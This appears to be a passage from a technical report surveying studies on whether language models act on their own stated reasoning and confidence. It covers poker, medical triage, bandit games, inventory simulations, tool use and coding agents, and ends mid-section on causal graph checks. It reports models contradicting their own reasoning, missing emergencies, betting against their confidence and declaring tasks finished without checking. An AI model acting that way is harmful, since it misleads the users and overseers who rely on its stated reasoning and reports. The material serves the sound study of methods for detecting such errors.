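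A model can draw a conclusion that its reasoning does not support, or it can state a conclusion and then do something else. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured these two failures separately in simulated Texas Hold'em poker.

To test whether models' actions matched their conclusions, Wang had them write a line beginning "DECISION:" just before the action the game would execute, which made the conclusion easy to extract. For comparison, Wang also used a simple program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion.

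| Model | Mismatch with explicit tag | Mismatch with free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | not measurable |

Most of the mismatch in the free text was an artefact of the program that searched it. The responses covered several possible actions, and the program often picked a rejected one. It also found a usable phrase in only 51% of Haiku's responses and 76% of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the program had almost nothing to search.

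The comparison is cleaner for Flash-Lite than for Haiku. Haiku's tagged rate has a narrow confidence interval (0.4% to 1.2%), which suggests it includes decisions from a larger, later run. The tag is also an easy test because the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. An agent that acts over many steps has more chances to depart from its stated conclusion.

To check the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang asked the models to write out their inputs and their rule. The inputs were the hand's equity (its estimated chance of winning) and the pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call). If calling costs 10 chips and the pot already holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

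In one decision, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule correctly. Under the rule, Haiku should have raised at any equity above 0.217, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents.

Wang compared each decision with a reference action, chosen by applying a similar rule to an equity estimated by simulation. Haiku's decision differed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 complete responses, and Wang could classify 653 of these errors. Wang also analyzed 466 errors by DeepSeek in the same way.

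| Cause of the error | Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the model's own stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

A mismatch check is designed to catch the errors in the second row, which make up a third of Haiku's errors and a twelfth of DeepSeek's. It might catch a few more, because a decision based on a bad equity estimate can also break the model's own rule. These counts cover only wrong decisions, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable poker, since the reference is a simple heuristic, not optimal play, but whether a decision breaks the model's own rule does not depend on the reference.

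In 99.5% of the 218 cases where Haiku broke its rule, it acted more cautiously than the rule required. If it had been bad at comparing numbers, the mistakes would have gone both ways. Recording the direction of each mismatch can therefore reveal a bias that counting mismatches alone would miss. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the hand, cut rule-breaking from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

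Wang advises asking for a conclusion in a fixed format instead of extracting it from prose. The share of responses that contain a readable conclusion also matters. DeepSeek produced the tag in only 62% of its responses, so its mismatch rate doesn't cover the other 38%.

### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Medical triage is a harder test because the rule linking the findings to the action is usually unstated. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient's situation. They ran each vignette in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. Each response contained an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence from 0 to 100%, and one of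 four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) wrongly recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 concerned either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and the other five were ketoacidosis cases in which the prompt included test results. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. The 52% error rate therefore applies to two conditions whose danger lies in how they progress, not to emergencies in general.

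In one response to the asthma case from the first section, the tool described raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then discounted the finding because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis cases, it often named the condition correctly but called it early or mild and cited the patient's alertness or normal potassium as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

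The five-step check would give mixed results on the explanations quoted in the study's supplement. In one asthma explanation, the situation was "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment", so a reader might well infer emergency care and flag the recommendation to wait. The conclusion in another was that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" but needed prompt evaluation. A reader who saw only that text could reasonably choose 24 to 48 hours, and the check would miss the error.

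Mount Sinai, where the researchers work, reported that the tool "often" recognised dangerous findings but still reassured the patient. The study quotes examples of this but does not count how often it happened.

Counting recognised warning signs and wrong recommendations separately does not show how many recommendations fail to follow from the reasoning. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* counted them separately for 50 high-risk responses per model to questions about breathing problems. Grok 4.1 recognised all the warning signs in 34 responses and recommended too little urgency in 11. Those 11 could all be among the 16 responses with incomplete recognition, or all among the 34 with complete recognition, so the number of mismatches could be anything from 0 to 11. Finding the number requires comparing the reasoning and the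 recommendation within each response.

The tool's stated confidence was a weak signal of error. In the published peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues report average confidence of 79.3% for correct triage and 76.1% for incorrect triage. With standard deviations of 8.5 and 8.0, the bell-curve formula from the previous section gives an AUROC of about 0.61. Even this may mostly reflect differences between easy and hard vignettes, because confidence did not significantly predict accuracy among responses to the same vignette. The averages cover all triage errors, including unnecessary urgency, so they do not show how confident the tool was in the 33 missed emergencies.

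In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave a rationale, a triage level and a confidence rating for each case. Of the 1,665 available confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so the ratings could not have flagged any of them. A check for mismatches between the rationale and the triage level could in principle have been run on the same responses.

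### How forced categories change the result

A reviewer of the study objected that real users do not make a model choose from four letters, and that a model allowed to answer freely might hedge or give different advice. The reviewer suggested collecting open-ended answers and mapping them to the categories afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the fixed format made scoring reproducible and reduced subjective interpretation. They had not tested any other prompt, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

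Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. They first wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each of two formats, with the model either choosing a lettered option or answering in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times by letter and 25 times in free text, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 6 and 25 times. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

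The effect reversed on the original vignettes, where six models missed 17% of emergencies with the original prompt and 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. When the same messages asked for a single letter, the models missed 21%. Every free-text "miss" was advice to seek care the same day, which the scorers had to place on a scale with nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient had to check or report. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from fitting nuanced advice into four categories.

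These results complicate the lesson from poker, because a fixed category avoids parsing errors but can also change the recommendation. Free text avoids that change, but someone has to interpret it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a separate response for each format, so their results do not show that any single response contradicted itself. Testing for that would require a model to give its advice in free text and then choose a letter in the same response.

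### RACE: how strongly the reasoning predicts the answer

A yes-or-no flag treats a slight mismatch like a flat contradiction. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, propose a graded score called RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation). The model under test gives one main answer and five more by random sampling, each with its reasoning. A smaller model then condenses each reasoning trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE adds four terms, and a higher total means a more suspect answer:

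S = S_AA + S_CA + S_CC + S_Coh

- S_AA measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning.
- S_CA measures how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers.
- S_CC measures how far the sampled reasoning contradicts the steps of the main reasoning, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer.
- S_Coh is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the condensed version, a rough sign of speculation.

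S_CA is the closest of the four to a mismatch check:

S_CA = (1/N) × Σᵢ H(Aᵢ | Q, C)

Here Q is the question, C is the condensed main reasoning, Aᵢ is the i-th of N sampled answers, and H is the average uncertainty per token when a model given Q and C has to produce Aᵢ. This is the same small model that condensed the traces, so the method also works for closed models.

One test question was where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. If the reasoning is that the company is Smith Barney, which is based in New York, the answer "New York" follows with little uncertainty, so S_CA is low. It would be just as low if Smith Barney were the wrong company. In the actual example, three of four answers were New York, but the company differed between traces. S_CC is meant to detect this kind of disagreement.

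RACE was tested on seven reasoning models and four sets of factual questions, against baselines that included token probabilities, P(True) and measures of agreement among sampled answers. It had a higher AUROC than every baseline in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the best baseline's.

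The contribution of each term is more relevant here. Wang, Su and colleagues scored the terms separately for five of the models on HotpotQA:

| Signal | AUROC across five models |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 0.776–0.810 |
| Contradictions between traces (S_CC) | 0.750–0.798 |
| Variation among answers (S_AA) | 0.742–0.782 |
| Reasoning predicts answers (S_CA) | 0.673–0.694 |
| Dropped entities (S_Coh) | 0.511–0.574 |

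On its own, the fit between reasoning and answer (S_CA) was a weaker signal than disagreement among answers or traces. Removing it from the full score lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01. It still seems to add some information, because when the researchers tuned the weights on part of the data, S_CA had or tied for the largest weight in all four trials. However, the terms have different scales, so a large weight may partly compensate for a small range.

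These AUROCs cover all answers. They do not show how well RACE would rank answers that a model gave with high stated confidence.

### CoRA: whether the reasoning justifies the confidence

An answer can fit its reasoning but still deserve less confidence than the model gives it. *CoRA* (Confidence-Rationale Alignment; Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that compares the model's confidence, C, with a score, Q, for how well the reasoning supports the chosen answer. C is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, not the confidence it states in words. The gap between C and Q could also serve as a check.

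A model judge produces Q. It sees the question, the options, any background facts, the reasoning and the chosen answer, but not the correct answer. The score combines general and task-specific criteria:

Q = 0.75 × Q_gen + 0.25 × Q_task − P

P is a penalty for severe structural failures or unsupported reasoning, and an answer that cannot be parsed gets a Q of zero. Q_gen is a weighted average of five criteria:

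| General criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning uses relevant evidence | 0.30 |
| Reasoning connects to the chosen answer | 0.25 |
| Reasoning addresses the task | 0.20 |
| Inferences are coherent | 0.20 |
| Structure is clear | 0.05 |

Q_task averages two criteria that depend on the subject, such as correctly computing and setting up quantities in maths. The connection between the reasoning and the chosen answer makes up only about 19% of the score (0.75 × 0.25). Well-written reasoning that points to a different option could therefore score fairly high, unless the judge also applies the penalty.

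If C is 0.95 and Q is 0.55, confidence exceeds support by 0.40. CoRA penalises this gap during training:

R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

R is the reward, and A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. T is a score that rises with support and confidence and falls as they diverge. For a wrong answer with confidence C = 0.95 and support Q = 0.55, the reward is −0.19 − 0.04 = −0.23. If more convincing reasoning raised Q to 0.95, the reward would be −0.19. At a fixed confidence, the formula gives a slightly higher reward to wrong answers with better-looking support.

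Xiong and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths, medical and elementary science questions. They compared CoRA with the untrained models, ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, CoRA had the smallest average gap between C and Q in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

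A smaller gap does not imply that errors are easier to detect. On medical questions, CoRA raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 51.8% to 55.6%, while the average support score rose from 0.81 to 0.94. Even if every right answer had a perfect support score, the 44.4% of answers that were wrong must have averaged at least 0.88:

(0.945 − 0.556) / 0.444 ≈ 0.88

Two other judges were stricter, but their scores still imply averages of at least 0.52 and 0.64 for the wrong answers. The judges therefore rated much of the reasoning behind wrong answers as well supported. Xiong and colleagues do not report an AUROC for the gap itself, so its value as an error signal remains unmeasured.

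### False alarms

The check raises a false alarm when a recommendation is right for reasons the model left out. Suppose the man with the head injury had mentioned earlier that a hospital had just scanned him and found no bleeding. A follow-up within 24 to 48 hours might then be sensible, even though the written reasoning still supports sending him to the emergency department. A reviewer who sees only the reasoning and the answer would flag the mismatch. The reviewer can resolve such cases by then checking the full conversation for a fact that explains it.

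A model can also give a right answer with faulty reasoning. In one of CoRA's examples, a model correctly chose the swallow with near-certainty, but its reasoning included the false claim that bats lay eggs. A low support score would make that correct answer look suspect.

Some false alarms come from the reader. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to map free-text advice to triage levels, and a physician audited 24 of the answers, a sample that over-represented difficult cases. The models agreed on only 13 of the 24. They were classifying explicit recommendations, and inferring an action from reasoning alone is probably harder. Letting the reader answer "cannot tell", or give a range such as "same day or sooner", would avoid some spurious mismatches but also miss some real ones.

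### Misses

A mismatch check doesn't catch a wrong action that follows from wrong reasoning, such as advice to wait based on the false claim that vomiting after a head injury is harmless. In poker, a model that underestimates its equity and correctly applies its rule can fold a hand it should have played, and the fold is consistent with everything it wrote. Inaccurate equity estimates accounted for over half of DeepSeek's classified errors.

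As models get better at reasoning, the errors this check misses may become a larger share of those that remain. DeepSeek, which was trained to reason, broke its own rule much less often than Haiku did, but its decisions matched the reference about as often as Haiku's. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

The worked example from the first section had 800 high-confidence answers, 80 of them wrong. Suppose a check wrongly flags 3% of the 720 right answers, or about 22. If it catches a third of the errors, the share that broke Haiku's own rule, it finds 27 of the 80, and 55% of its flags are correct. If it catches only 8.4%, DeepSeek's share, it finds 7, and 24% of its flags are correct. Both rates are better than the 10% expected from flagging at random, but the second check misses 73 of the 80 confident errors. The 3% is an assumption, and the poker shares come from decisions at every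 level of confidence, so the true figures for confident errors could be better or worse.

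## Checking whether an agent acts on its stated beliefs

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as placing orders or editing files, and receives the result of each one before choosing the next. A tester can compare each action with anything the agent wrote earlier, not only with the reasoning given for that action. But the agent may have had good reason to change a belief it stated ten steps earlier, so the tester also has to check what new information the agent has received since.

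Mismatches can also do more harm the longer they last. If a purchasing agent writes that weekly demand has risen from 20 units to 30 but keeps ordering 20, it falls another 10 units short every week. Researchers use the term *knowing–doing gap* for this failure, in which a model states or works out what the situation requires and then does something else.

### A bandit game with a known right action

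Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a game where a formula fixes the right action. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the player chooses repeatedly among options, here coloured buttons, each of which pays random rewards around its own unknown average. With 50 presses, the player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) does this by scoring every button and pressing the one with the highest score:

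UCB = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses, and an untried button has an infinite score.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. It played 64 games, making 3,200 decisions in total. They counted its working as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the figures were slightly off.

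The working was correct in 87% of decisions. After correct working, however, the model pressed the button with the highest score only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the *greedy* choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (Other passages of the paper put correct working at 89% and greedy choices at 64%.)

In one round, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times, and no other button. It gave blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47. Both scores were too low (the formula gives about 1.6 for each), but these errors didn't matter because every untried button had an infinite score. The model noted those infinite scores and said it would explore the buttons later, but then named green as the button with the highest score and pressed it. Its conclusion contradicted its scores but matched its action, so comparing only the conclusion with the action would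 not have revealed the contradiction.

The 58% greedy figure measures only a failure to explore. Once the player has tried every button, the best tried button is the best overall, and choosing it counts as correct, so every greedy error happened while at least one button was untried. In a separate test, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start, and it then did almost as well as UCB. The 3,200 decisions are also not independent, since an untried button that the model ignores in one round still has an infinite score in the next.

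### STOCKTAKE: misreading a situation or responding badly to it

Most tasks have no formula for the right action, so a bad result could mean that the agent either misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. To distinguish these, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates 26 weeks of an importer's stock orders. Six hidden conditions affect costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the agent sees noisy signs of these conditions, such as sales figures and port waiting times, and must write a rationale before placing an order. The agent's actions don't affect when the conditions change, so every model faces the same events.

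Demand normally averages 20 units a week and rises to 30 in a seasonal peak. If sales jump and the agent doesn't mention demand in its rationale, it has apparently failed to infer the change. If it writes that demand has risen but orders as before, it has inferred the change but failed to act on it. Once its spare stock runs out, it will lose about 10 sales a week at $20 each. Sea freight would have cost about $4 a unit but takes at least three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week.

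Deb and Krishnan scored inference by having GPT-5 mini read each rationale and list the conditions it described as current problems. They scored the actions by comparing the agent's total cost with those of two fixed policies. The basic policy tops up stock to the same target every week and ignores all warning signs. The reference policy uses the weekly data to update a probability for each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action.

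Skill = (C_basic − C_agent) / (C_basic − C_reference)

Here C is total cost, so an agent has a skill of 0 if it matches the basic policy and 1 if it matches the reference. In one run, the basic policy cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude Sonnet 5 a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

The comparison only works if the reference policy has no information that the agent lacks. When ship traffic through the canal first collapses, for example, a real closure and a false alarm produce identical figures for a week. A policy with access to the truth would pay for the longer route only in a real closure. Compared with that policy, an agent that guessed wrong would seem to have ordered badly when it had only lacked the information. STOCKTAKE's reference policy also has to infer whether a closure is real. Its one advantage is that it has the exact probabilities with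 which conditions change, while the agent gets only a description in words, so some of an agent's shortfall can still come from worse inference.

| Model | Problems named | Skill | Stockouts, problem named | Stockouts, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

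All four models named most problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on average than the policy that ignored every warning.

Deb and Krishnan call the fourth column the knowing–doing rate. It counts only the weeks in which the agent correctly named the problem, and gives the share of them in which it still ran out of stock. They warn against ranking models by this rate. Stockouts were more common when the agent had named the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. Some stockouts also result from orders placed weeks earlier. A model can also avoid stockouts by overspending. For example, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, even though 117 were already on the way and demand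 was about 20 a week.

Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in the run with a skill of 0.26. It identified congestion at the port in week 16. In week 22, with no stock left, it ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover, although the congestion was holding up deliveries. The five-step check from the previous section would probably pass this decision because it follows from the written reasoning, but that reasoning wrongly treats delayed shipments as available stock. Naming a problem is a low bar for "knowing" about it, so STOCKTAKE's gap includes bad reasoning that comparing the rationale with the action would miss.

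A rationale can also leave out information that the model has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of three open models as they played games with hidden information, including a poker variant. In four of five tests, the probes identified hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. Acting optimally on these decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. That figure compares the models' play with a calculated best response, so it measures missed opportunities rather than self-contradiction.

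### Bets, searches and challenged answers

When a belief is a confidence score, a tester can check whether the model's actions fit the score. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models this way, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the experiment, it measures confidence as a stated number, the probability of the token for "true" over "false", or agreement among 100 sampled answers.

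**Bets.** The models bet on 366 questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Each prompt gave a market price and told the model to estimate the probability, compare it with the price and bet up to $100. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, with "Yes" priced at 0.454. A model that puts the probability at 0.554 should bet on "Yes". If its goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, the fraction to stake is

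f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is its probability and q the price. That comes to 0.100/0.546, or $18.30.

No model bet on the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Inability to do the task explains little of this, since every model except Gemma picked the right side in practice bets on a fair coin. Each model also mostly chose the same side when the goal changed from maximising money to maximising the logarithm of money, so the bets weren't random. However, unlike the token-probability measure, the betting prompt asked for a fresh estimate and let the model reason first. A model that bet against its first estimate may therefore have been following its second.

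Pal and colleagues had the models answer 400 trivia questions, then showed them each one again in a new conversation with a search tool. In the prompt, they described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to use it only when unsure. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions answered without a search. A model that searched less with every step up in confidence would score +1.

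Most scores were positive but moderate. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and for Llama's token probabilities, and models often skipped the search even when their confidence was near zero. Even a perfect score would not guarantee safety. A model that ran a search on 10% of its least confident answers and 1% of its most confident ones, with even steps in between, would score +1 while leaving 90% of its least confident answers unchecked.

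A simulated user challenged the model by telling it that its answer was incorrect. A consistent model would defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On the same scale, with confidence measured from token probabilities and scores averaged over four question sets, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini scored −0.17, so it was slightly more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in. Asking the three open models to state their confidence with each answer raised their scores by 0.19 on average when confidence was measured by sampling.

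The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have a different problem with tools. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools that 18 models said they would need with the tools they used. On 398 tasks that needed no tool, such as translation, GPT-5.5 correctly said so 68% of the time but used none only 33% of the time. So in at least 35% of these tasks, it used a tool after saying it needed none.

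On tasks that did need tools, GPT-5.5 scored 98% for naming the right ones and 94% for using them. Those tasks required things like live data, which a model cannot have memorised, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would reliably search for facts it has only partly memorised. Skipping a needed search can leave a wrong answer in place, whereas an unnecessary search mostly wastes time and money.

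### Confidence as a gate

A confidence gate is a rule such as "search, or ask a person, whenever confidence is below 70%". The search experiment suggests that the surrounding software should enforce the rule, because the model may skip the search if left to apply the rule itself. The confidence estimate should also come from the conversation in which the model acts, since the bets show that an earlier estimate may have little effect on a later decision. If the model changes its answer after a challenge, the new answer needs a new confidence score.

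Such precautions may still be necessary even though Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks a model's willingness to commit to an answer. Kumaran's models could see the rated answer when they decided whether to abstain, whereas the bets and searches took place in new conversations.

Good calibration does not ensure that a model acts on its stated beliefs. Across the seven models, consistency correlated weakly with calibration (0.17 on average) and more strongly with task performance (0.51 on average), though seven models allow only rough estimates. Pal and colleagues also report higher consistency for sampled agreement than for stated confidence (0.61 against 0.36), with similar calibration. However, they used sampling only for the challenges and stated confidence only for the bets and searches, so the two results are not directly comparable.

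### Strained coherence in coding agents

None of the studies above tests whether a mismatch predicts failure in the same run. In the bandit game, a press that goes against the correct scores is by definition a mistake. Pal and colleagues measured whether bets fitted the models' confidence, not whether they won. Li and colleagues found that models with better judgement about tools also completed more tasks, but that doesn't show which tasks will fail. STOCKTAKE records costs, but its knowing–doing rate does not track them.

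Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, did test a mismatch as a predictor. *Strained coherence* is their term for a pattern in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then takes an action that does not resolve it. The acknowledgement must be quotable and must name the conflict, which can be between

- a tool's output and the plan
- two of the agent's inferences
- a constraint and something the agent derived
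- the environment and a premise of the task.

An uncertainty that the agent states but leaves unresolved also qualifies. The agent resolves a conflict if it gathers information that could settle it, argues explicitly for one side, or revises the plan to accommodate both sides.

In one task, the agent had to recover a network of causes from data, knowing that a variable U had no causes within the network. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U, and the agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint. It then reversed the arrows without investigating why the algorithm had produced them, and it failed the task.

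Several similar patterns do not count:

| Pattern | Why it is not strained coherence |
|---|---|
| Hedged commitment | The agent is unsure but commits to a path as the best available option |
| Reasoning-rich iteration | The agent notes the limits of one approach and tries a different one |
| Rational uncertainty | The agent gathers evidence before accepting that a premise is false |
| Silent overreach | The agent applies a rule beyond its scope but acknowledges no conflict |
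| Unverified success claim | The agent declares the task finished without checking |
| Environment-induced loop | The agent repeats a failed action because of a tool or system fault |

An agent shows strained coherence when it keeps trying variants of one failed approach or continues to rely on a premise despite overwhelming evidence against it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a model judge, applied these rules to 44 runs of an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line coding problems. Of the 16 runs the judge flagged, 15 failed (94% precision), as did 13 of the 28 it did not flag (46%). Overall, 64% of runs failed, and the judge flagged 54% of those failures (recall). These counts give an AUROC of 0.74. The judge's prompt included examples from three of the flagged runs. Excluding those runs, 12 of the 13 flagged runs failed.

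A much simpler method did about as well. Pandya and colleagues counted words and phrases such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" in each run and split the runs at the median count, which gave an AUROC of 0.78. When they set the word-count threshold to flag 16 runs, the same number as the judge, it caught 14 failures, one fewer than the judge. The judge's main advantage is that it quotes both the acknowledgement and the action, so a reviewer knows where to look. The two methods also complement each other, since all 10 runs that both flagged were failures.

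The result was weaker for a second agent, built on Gemma 4 31B. Of its 12 flagged runs, 9 failed (75%), compared with 17 of its 31 unflagged runs (55%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Thirteen of the 43 Gemma runs contained no reasoning text for the judge to read. Among the third of Qwen runs with the least reasoning text, flagged runs failed less often than unflagged ones.

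In the failed Qwen runs that the judge flagged, the first flag also came late, at a median of 84% of the way through, with nine steps left. No human annotators checked the flags, so the judge may be detecting something else that accompanies failure, such as long deliberation on a hard task.

Strained coherence only partly fits the definition of a confident error. An agent that acknowledges a conflict has shown a sign of doubt, so its failure looks confident only to someone who reads a final message announcing success and not the trace. Pandya and colleagues do not report how often flagged runs ended with such a message. Because the check looks for an acknowledgement, it misses errors that the agent never notices.

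## Checking whether the causal claims fit together

To test for causal coherence, the tester lists the cause-and-effect claims in an answer and compares them. This can reveal conflicts that are not mentioned in the answer. It can also catch some errors that a mismatch check misses because the action follows from the reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicts itself.

### Turning an answer into a signed graph

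In an invented example, a retailer asks a model whether discounts would reduce its high cancellation rate. The model replies that discounts increase orders, that more orders slow delivery, and that slower delivery raises the cancellation rate. It then concludes that discounts will cut the cancellation rate.

A tester can draw these claims as a directed graph. Each event or quantity is a node, and each causal claim is an arrow from cause to effect. The arrow has a plus sign if increasing the cause increases the effect, and a minus sign if it reduces the effect.

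| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Orders | + |
| Orders | Delivery time | + |
| Delivery time | Cancellation rate | + |
| Discounts | Cancellation rate (the conclusion) | − |

The tester lists the conclusion separately from the other causal links, notes when each event happened, and merges different names for the same thing, such as "slow shipping" and "longer delivery". Words like "because" help locate causal claims, but many claims don't use them. The tester must also leave out links that seem obvious but don't appear in the answer, since adding them would repair the reasoning being tested.

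The finished graph allows four tests:

- Does each cause come before its effect?
- Do the links lead from the proposed cause to the stated conclusion?
- Do their signs agree with the conclusion?
- Does the model affirm each link when asked about it alone?

A language model can do the extraction. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert 750 diagnostic explanations into graphs. Five models had written the explanations for 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most arrows run from a finding to a diagnosis, with labels such as "supports" and "argues against". These labels resemble plus and minus signs, but they describe evidence rather than causation. For example, a rash can support a diagnosis of measles without causing the disease.

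Patel, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, compared 30 of the graphs with the original text. Patel judged 1,754 of their 1,783 links (98.4%) correct and found that the graphs contained 94.8% of the clinically important relationships in the text. No second reviewer checked these judgements.

Node names were far less stable than links. When GPT-5.4 processed the same explanation twice, the names in the two graphs overlapped by only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction, the overlap was 0.125. The measure understates agreement somewhat, because a category of node that is missing from both graphs counts as no overlap. Unstable names still matter for a causal check, because if "slow shipping" and "longer delivery" remain separate nodes, the path from discounts to cancellations breaks and the tester finds a gap that isn't in the answer.

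### Timing: a drug prescribed after the cough began

Testing the order of events requires no theory of how the cause works. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes the best-known example, an informal test by Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician. The prompt tells the model to act as a lung specialist, find what triggered a patient's cough, and ask for clarification until it is confident. The patient, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain, started coughing two months ago. She then went for a routine check-up, forgot to mention the cough, and left with a new prescription for enalapril, a blood pressure drug.

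Dry cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors such as enalapril. Here the cough began before the patient took enalapril, so the drug cannot have triggered it. In September 2025, all eight models that Farag tested still attributed the cough to enalapril, and none asked for clarification. Some told the patient to stop taking it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed the drug even though it had written that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose". A timing check on that text alone would find the contradiction. If a model doesn't mention when the cough started, the tester has to take the dates from the prompt.

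Farag repeated the test in March 2026 with 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. Grok 4.20 was sometimes right, and its correct answers almost always came from runs where its internal debate lasted longer than 33 seconds. The other 11 models failed every time, so comparing repeated answers from any one of them would have given no warning.

This is one vignette, and its answer key is debatable. Farag's answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn, but the prompt alone doesn't rule out other causes such as asthma. The timing still rules out enalapril, whatever the real trigger was, so a timing check can reject a cause without identifying the right one. The check would wrongly flag a claim that enalapril only made an existing cough worse, so the extraction has to distinguish starting a symptom from aggravating it.

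### Reach and sign: the discount example

In the discount answer, the links reach the conclusion, since the arrows lead from discounts through orders and delivery time to cancellations. If the model had left out the effect of orders on delivery time, the path would have had a gap. A gap may be a harmless omission that any reader would fill, or it may hide a false step.

To find the direction in which a path pushes its final effect, one multiplies the signs along it:

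(+) × (+) × (+) = +

By the model's own claims, discounts raise the cancellation rate, but the conclusion has a minus sign. The tester flags the answer.

The conclusion could still be true if discounts also affect cancellations by a second path. Customers who bought at a discount may be less likely to find a better price elsewhere, and so less likely to cancel. If the effects are proportional and the graph has no loops, the total effect is the sum over all paths, with the effects multiplied along each path:

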